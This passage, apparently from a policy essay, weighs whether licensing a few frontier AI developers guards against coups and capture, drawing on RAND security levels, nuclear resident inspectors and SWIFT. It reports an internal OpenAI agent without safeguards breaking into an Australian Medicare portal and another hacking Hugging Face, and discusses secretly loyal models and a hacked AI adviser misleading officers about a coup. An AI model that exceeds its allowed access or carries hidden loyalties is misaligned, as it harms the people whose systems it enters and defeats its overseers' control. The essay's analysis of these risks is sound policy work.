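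The Pentagon already buys from several developers. On 31 August 2026, it added Grok and ChatGPT to an internal AI portal that already offered Google's Gemini, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). Anthropic's removal also led generals to call smaller defence companies, according to *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026). Start-ups of that size are unlikely to train frontier models, so they may give the Pentagon more vendors without giving it another independent source of AI.

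Having several vendors also does little good if most people use the same one. In one scenario in *AI-enabled coups*, several companies supply an army with AI advisers, but most officers use the best one. Plotters hack that adviser and make it tell all those officers at once that the coup has already succeeded with broad military support.

Buying from several vendors mainly protects against insider capture, partly because one developer's AI could review another's designs for secret loyalties. It protects much less against government capture, as the Pentagon's replacement of Anthropic suggests. Toh and Mullins note that the Pentagon's agreements with Anthropic's rivals appear to give it more control over how it uses their models.

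This policy could work nearly as well with three developers as with ten, as long as all three are good enough. If one of the three falls behind and another refuses the government's terms, the armed forces again have only one supplier.

### Selling every model used internally

Cotra proposes requiring AI companies to sell any model they use internally, so that an executive couldn't plan a takeover with AI that nobody else had. The rule would also help competitors keep up, because they could use the leader's best model in their own research.

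The rule would need careful drafting, because a company could evade it by offering a model at an absurdly high price, or by selling a slow version with strict safeguards while running a million unrestricted copies itself. The company would also need some time to test a model before selling it, and could use the model for months of useful work while calling it testing. Cotra wants a third party to check that companies comply.

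The larger difficulty is that some models may be too dangerous to sell to everyone. *AI-enabled coups* suggests that companies should ideally share general reasoning and strategy abilities with the public, but if that is too risky, they should at least share them with many of their own employees, auditors, legislators and officials. A president would find it harder to outmanoeuvre a legislature that could use the same AI.

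Combined with a release licence, a strict version of this rule would bar a developer from using a model internally once the government had refused to let it sell the model. That would prevent refusals from giving companies exclusive access, but it would also let a president use a refusal to stop a company's research as well as its sales.

The duty to sell does not prevent secret loyalties. If a model secretly served the chief executive, selling it widely would spread the problem but also give outsiders more chances to discover it.

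### Training models to put the law first

Cotra also proposes requiring companies to train models to obey the law rather than the company. Internal controls would make it difficult for anyone, including the chief executive, to secretly train them to do otherwise. A third party would again check compliance.

Having models put the law first is the only one of the four proposals that could directly obstruct both executives and presidents, because such a model would refuse a clearly illegal order from either. It would be useful with any number of developers, but having several would still help, since a model that obeyed an order rival models refused would deserve investigation.

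The weakness is that it can be hard to tell what the law requires. As *AI-enabled coups* notes, authorities may disagree during a constitutional crisis, and an AI system may not know enough about a situation to tell whether an order is legal. A leader could also use AI to write persuasive legal justifications for a coup. Some steps that would help a coup, such as planting a secret loyalty in an AI system, might not be illegal unless legislators banned them.

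A ruler who controls the courts can make an abuse legal. In Peru, a compliant judge handed Channel 2 to shareholders loyal to Montesinos, and an AI system that always obeyed court rulings would have helped carry out the decision. One reader of Cotra's essay thought partial or full nationalization was more likely than a company overpowering the state, and worried that the president would then influence what values developers gave their models. Training models to obey the law is meant as a safeguard, but if the government decides what "obeying the law" means, it could use that training to capture every developer at once.

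### One training project with many sellers

A more detailed version of the single Western project that Forethought discusses would limit the project to doing the initial training, testing for catastrophic risks and building the AI agents it needed for its own research. At least six private companies would adapt its models, turn them into products and compete to sell access to them.

This would end the race between Western developers, so it could allow more time for safety work than the other proposals. It would also limit some abuses of monopoly, because the project couldn't charge customers monopoly prices or spend huge profits on lobbying, and no single seller could decide who got access to AI.

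This check would be much weaker against capture. The project's leaders would have its research agents before the sellers had anything comparable. If they planted a secret loyalty in the original model, every seller might pass it on to customers. The sellers would employ some people who could look for one, and their business would depend on customers' trust. But the sellers would also depend on the project for their next model, so accusing it would be risky.

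Three licensed developers that each trained their own models would provide better checks than a single project whose models were sold by twenty companies. With a single project, an executive would have no equally capable rival to fear, and a president might be able to take control of all Western frontier AI by replacing one director.

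## Whether fewer developers are easier to monitor and secure

Defenders of licensing could accept that three developers check one another less well than ten would and still prefer three, because they want the state to do the checking. Their best argument is that qualified inspectors and secure data centres are scarce. Few people understand frontier AI well enough to inspect a developer, and fewer still have a security clearance. A data centre that could keep out a determined intelligence service takes years to build. Keeping one post staffed day and night takes about five people, so a government with sixty qualified inspectors could staff twelve posts. That is enough for four posts at each of three developers, but not for even one at each of fifteen.

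A short list of licensed developers also makes unlicensed ones easier to spot. If only three companies may do frontier training, regulators would have reason to question a fourth that orders a hundred thousand advanced chips. Inspectors who stay with one developer can learn how it normally trains and uses its models, which gives them a better chance of noticing when an executive does something unusual.

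### RAND's security levels

How much protection a developer needs depends on who is attacking it. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the research institute RAND defined five security levels (SL) by the strongest attacker that each should be able to stop:

| Level | Attacker | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
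| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A cybercrime syndicate or an insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state's routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | A leading state's top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Developers don't publish their security levels. In May 2025, Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads an industry task force on SL5, informally estimated that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, that a few might have had some SL4 measures, and that others were well behind (Thiergart 2025, *Security*). Developers have probably improved since. But the first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* came out only in May 2026, so the industry was still working out what the top level requires.

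Thiergart thinks companies could reach SL4 separately, but that SL5 would require the government and the whole industry to work together. This supports licensing only a few developers, since the government can help only a limited number of them. She also doubts that the government's usual security methods would work, because clearances take too long, many of the developers' technical staff are not US citizens, and restricting each researcher to a small part of the project would slow the work too much.

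Forethought's estimate that the government could secure two to five projects was for SL4, and perhaps SL5. Rose Hadshar gave it in reply to a critic who thought several projects would be only as secure as the worst-guarded one. The critic is right that a thief can choose the easiest target, but Hadshar argued that whether each project is secure enough matters more than the gap between one project and several. Her range is a personal judgement, not based on a count of available staff or buildings.

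### What grows with the number of firms

Forethought divides a developer's attack surface (the places where an attacker might get in) into two parts. One part grows with the number of projects, because each has its own security systems. The other grows with total size, because every extra employee or building is another possible way in.

Here is an example with invented figures. Ten developers employ 1,000 people each. Each year, every company has a 2% chance of a break-in by outsiders who exploit a security flaw, and every employee has a one in 10,000 chance of selling secrets. The chance of at least one break-in is 18%. If licensing leaves three companies, which hire everyone from the other seven, the chance of a break-in falls to 6%. But the chance that at least one employee sells secrets stays at 63%, because there are still 10,000 employees.

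Three companies could protect their secrets better than ten if they needed fewer staff in total, or if they used their larger budgets to vet people more carefully. They could also do worse, since a spy inside one of them might reach a third of the industry's secrets rather than a tenth. The three may still have dozens of data centres to guard between them.

The techniques and know-how that make AI systems better, the subject of RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), are harder to protect than model weights. A developer can keep its weights in a few places and lock them down, but techniques are spread across code, documents, experiments and people's heads, and somebody can pass one on in a short conversation or read it off a screen. The report lists 44 ways to steal them. A thief still needs chips and a training run to use a stolen technique, but a rival state can supply both.

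Having fewer developers should help most against remote theft of model weights, which is the threat defenders of licensing usually have in mind, and much less against an employee who knows how the models work.

### Inspectors who work at nuclear plants

Nuclear power is an example of continuous oversight of a limited number of sites. The United States had 94 commercial reactors at 54 plants in March 2026, according to EIA's *How many nuclear power plants are in the United States*. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps at least two of its own resident inspectors at every plant, most of whom live nearby.

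The NRC's resident inspector programme began as a trial in 1974 and became a full programme in 1978, the year before the accident at Three Mile Island. The NRC says the inspectors visit the control room, read the operators' logs, watch tests and repairs, and ask employees about any safety concerns. They sometimes visit at night or at weekends. They also receive allegations from staff, and their findings appear in public quarterly reports, according to the NRC's *Resident Inspector Program*. In December 2022 there were about 150 inspectors, including some at fuel factories and construction sites.

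NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) puts the standard inspections at 2,012 hours a year for a typical site with two reactors. Across 54 plants, that comes to roughly 109,000 hours a year, or about sixty full-time inspectors. The same number of inspectors divided among three AI developers would give each about twenty.

An AI inspector could work much as a reactor inspector does, by reading the logs of internal model use, checking who has access to versions without safeguards, and taking complaints from engineers. But a frontier model is out of date within months, while a reactor stays much the same for decades. Inspectors also know what a safe reactor looks like, whereas nobody has a reliable test for whether a model has a secret loyalty.

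The comparison also weakens the argument that inspectors are too scarce to watch many developers. The NRC watches 54 sites, several times as many as any plausible number of American frontier developers, so the government could watch fifteen developers if it could recruit enough inspectors. Recruiting is the hard part, because someone who can audit a frontier training run can earn far more at the company doing it. But Congress could pay inspectors more, which might be easier than deciding which companies to close.

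Inspectors can also get too close to the people they inspect, a worry Congress raised about the resident inspector programme. To protect inspectors' objectivity, the NRC discourages them from socialising with plant employees and moves them to another plant after seven years at most. The NRC has 54 plants to move inspectors between, but if there were only three AI developers, an inspector would run out of new companies after two moves, and if there were only one, the inspector would have no other company to move to.

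### What happened to inspection hours

Standard inspection hours per American nuclear plant have fallen as reactors have closed, which is evidence against the idea that having fewer sites means more attention for each. Since 2000, thirteen reactors have shut down and four have started or restarted, while standard inspections have dropped from about 2,165 hours per site to 2,012.

In March 2026 the NRC approved a much larger cut of 38%, which includes some changes made the year before. Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026) puts the new total at 1,245 hours. NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* says inspectors will do some work remotely and record fewer minor findings. In April the commissioners also voted to halve the resources for security inspections. Until then the NRC had led mock attacks on the plants to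 test their guards, but by 2028 the plants will run these drills themselves while the NRC observes, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

The NRC has a reasonable case for its reforms. The events that bring a plant closer to an accident have become about 60% less frequent since 2000, emergency shutdowns have roughly halved, and the two resident inspectors are staying. But the agency was also following a law from Congress and an executive order from President Trump that required it to be more efficient. In September the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) asked in a letter whether the NRC had properly considered the combined effect of its reforms on safety, security and independent oversight.

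Licensing fewer AI developers would allow a government to inspect each one more closely, but would not ensure that it does. The government could just as easily spend less on inspection, especially after a few years without incidents. A licensing law could guard against this by setting a minimum number of inspectors for each developer.

### Stronger attackers

A company that holds a third of frontier capability is a more valuable target than one that holds a tenth. Forethought similarly worries that China might see a merger into a single Western project as a sign that the United States was committing fully to AI development, and respond by trying much harder to steal the weights.

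In RAND's security levels, a state's routine operation has a budget of roughly $10 million, and a top-priority operation has roughly $1 billion. A merged project that improved from SL3 to SL4 would be safer against routine operations but could still lose its weights to a top-priority one. If it had stayed small enough to attract only routine operations, SL4 would have been enough.

This objection is weaker against licensing than against a merger. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already have the models that a foreign intelligence service would most like to steal, and closing their trailing competitors would not make those models much more attractive. But spies would have fewer targets, so they would probably spend more time on each of the three.

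### When extra guards add risk

The political scientist Scott Sagan questioned whether more guards always mean more security in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). He was writing after the attacks of September 2001, when the obvious way to protect nuclear plants was to put more armed people around them. He gave three reasons why this could backfire:

- Each new guard might be the one who helps the attackers.
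- Guards may relax because they assume that somebody else is watching.
- Managers who feel well protected may take risks that they would otherwise have avoided.

The first is the most important for AI. Suppose each guard independently has an 80% chance of stopping an outside attack and a 1% chance of being a traitor who can single-handedly let the attackers in. An attack then succeeds 21% of the time with one guard, 3.7% with three, 4.9% with five, and 9.6% with ten. Each guard after the third adds more risk of betrayal than protection.

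The numbers are invented, and the result assumes that one traitor is enough to open the door. If opening it takes two guards, the chance that ten guards include enough traitors is only about 0.4%. So Sagan's point supports limiting how far any one guard is trusted more than it supports doing without guards. Requiring two guards can still fail if traitors recruit each other. In 1984, two of Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi's bodyguards killed her after planning it together.

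Licensing would put more people inside each developer, including inspectors, government security staff and auditors. Nuclear inspectors walk around the plants they inspect without an escort, which makes them hard to deceive. An inspector at an AI developer with the same freedom and a copy of the weights would be a new security risk. Letting inspectors read logs and run tests but not copy the model would keep much of the benefit.

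### Three incidents at the leading developers

In 2026, at least three security failures at OpenAI and Anthropic became public. These are two of the three companies that a strict regime would probably license.

The first involved OpenAI's own AI. On 19 June, one of its internal agents, which lacked the usual safeguards, was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency and then broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by another. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents released by the Australian government to trace what happened next:

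- By 12 August, up to 54 days after the breach, OpenAI's security team had found it during a review of billions of agent runs.
- On 10 September, OpenAI emailed the Australian agency, using an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the message about 36 hours later.
- Nine days after the email, the news reached the prime minister's office.

Australia's prime minister complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell the country (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It had found no sign that the agent reached patients' records.

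Twenty inspectors at OpenAI might not have noticed the breach any sooner, because no team of people can read billions of logs. Finding it quickly would have taken better automated monitoring. Inspectors could have shortened the four weeks between OpenAI's discovery and its email, but so could a law requiring prompt disclosure, however many developers there were. Licensing only a few developers would have helped most in Australia, where an official who dealt regularly with OpenAI would not have had to find the warning in a public inbox.

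iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports another slow discovery. People familiar with the investigation said OpenAI did not notice its agent's attack on Hugging Face until well after someone else had contained it and alerted the FBI.

The second incident involved an OpenAI engineer, whom the FBI arrested in October. Prosecutors accuse him of hiding a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) gives the details from the Justice Department's press release. OpenAI believes the device, which was wrapped in toilet paper, was installed on about 28 September. Staff found it two days later, and security footage had shown the engineer near the room, which he was not authorized to enter. He later left a bag unattended, and security staff found a similar recorder inside.

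Officials say the listening device was meant to capture sensitive conversations about OpenAI's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). Prosecutors also allege that the engineer accused of planting it had been in contact with the Saudi royal family, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026). He has pleaded not guilty.

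If the allegations are true, they partly support the defenders of licensing, since a large company with cameras and security staff caught the device within two days. They also fit RAND's warning about know-how, because a microphone could have picked up executives discussing the company's methods even if the weights were secure. Nobody knows how many similar devices have gone unnoticed.

In the third incident, the security start-up Cathedral said its AI agents took less than 12 hours to get into Anthropic's business systems through a supplier's software, and that they reached salary records and internal messages. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026) reported that Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion, which exposed some customers' contact and account details but no model weights, source code or conversations. Anthropic also said that Cathedral had exaggerated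 the danger and broken the rules of its bug-reporting programme. Anthropic evidently protected its most valuable assets better than its office software. Closing other AI developers would not have removed the weakness, because it was in software from outside the industry.

The incidents show that a developer can be one of only three at the top, with a great deal of money and attention, and still take weeks to find out what its own AI has done. They are not evidence that ten developers would have done better, because smaller companies with smaller security teams may have had breaches that they never discovered.

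### How watching turns into control

The main problem with the defenders' reply is that it assumes the monitor can be trusted, when the monitor may be the one who seizes control.

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained how this can happen. Networks such as global finance and the internet tend to grow around a few hubs, because new users gain most by joining the hubs that most others already use. A state with legal authority over a hub can collect the information that passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after a prison design in which one guard can watch every cell. The state can also cut others off from the network, which they call the chokepoint effect.

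One of their main examples is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries the messages banks use to arrange international payments. It serves more than 11,000 institutions, and a bank without it struggles to do business abroad. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury used subpoenas to get records from SWIFT's data centre in Virginia to trace terrorists' money. The public didn't learn of this until 2006. In 2012, SWIFT disconnected about thirty Iranian banks after pressure from Washington and a legal order from the European Union. It suspended Iranian banks again in 2018, when the United States restored its sanctions, even though European governments opposed them.

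The United States used SWIFT first for surveillance and later for exclusion, without owning or running it. European governments tried to get around it with INSTEX, which opened in 2019, completed one transaction and closed in 2023. An alternative is much more useful if it already exists when the pressure starts, which is a reason to want other AI developers in business before anyone needs them.

Three licensed AI developers could become hubs of the same kind. Logs that inspectors collect to catch a rogue executive would also show what hospitals, journalists and opposition parties ask their AI systems. A president could use the power to suspend dangerous models to cut off a political enemy. If developers needed government guards and staff with security clearances to reach SL5, officials could also decide who entered the data centre and who kept a job there. The government could acquire all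 these powers for good reasons and end up close to controlling the companies.

In Farrell and Newman's account, however, a state's power over hubs depends on whether it has legal authority over them and institutions that let it use that authority, more than on how many hubs there are. Users would be safer if they could run a good open-weight model on their own computers, where no inspector sees the logs, or if some of the developers were in other countries.

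The danger is also greater with AI developers than with SWIFT because a frontier model can do work. SWIFT could only tell the Treasury who was paying whom, or stop a payment. An official who can give a frontier model orders, as well as watch and block its users, can use it as a workforce.

### Thieves, insiders and governments

Whether state monitoring helps depends on who is trying to take control.

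Government support helps a great deal against thieves, including foreign governments. The state knows more than any company about foreign spies, can prosecute them, and shares the developer's interest in preventing theft. Having fewer developers probably helps too. Three developers would be more likely than ten to avoid any theft at all, provided that each of the three was less than about three times as likely to have its weights stolen as each of the ten. Three companies with proper government support could probably meet that condition.

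Whether having fewer developers makes it easier to guard against insiders depends on how senior the insiders are. A developer's own security team will usually welcome help against an engineer with a hidden microphone. Outside inspectors are most valuable against a chief executive, who can tell that team not to investigate, as long as the executive can't dismiss the inspectors or limit what they see. They would need to monitor how the company uses its models internally. The official reviews of 2026 didn't do this, because they tested models for hacking ability before release. Inspectors would still struggle to find a secret loyalty in a model, but they might find the people who helped plant it, or give a worried employee someone to talk to.

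Inspectors may be useless, or even harmful, as a safeguard against the government that employs them. A president who controls the inspectorate can use it to learn which developers are weak, who works there and how their systems run. Licensing only a few developers makes this easier, because there are fewer companies to learn about and fewer people to win over. Better security doesn't help when the president's own staff already have some of the access it is meant to restrict.

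Inspectors could warn the country about the plans of a president or a developer's executives if they answered to an independent commission, published their findings and reported to Congress as well as the White House. Congress could also separate monitoring from control. Inspectors might be able to read a developer's logs but not change its models, and any order to suspend a model or hand it over would need a judge's approval. Waiting for approval would slow down an honest official in an emergency, so the law might allow a suspension of a few days before the judge had to rule.

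The NRC was supposed to have that kind of independence. Its five commissioners serve fixed terms, and no more than three can belong to the same party. In June 2025, President Trump dismissed one of them, Christopher Hanson, who said the president had given no cause. A president could do the same to an AI inspectorate with this structure, and one who wanted its help in taking over a developer could start by replacing its leaders.
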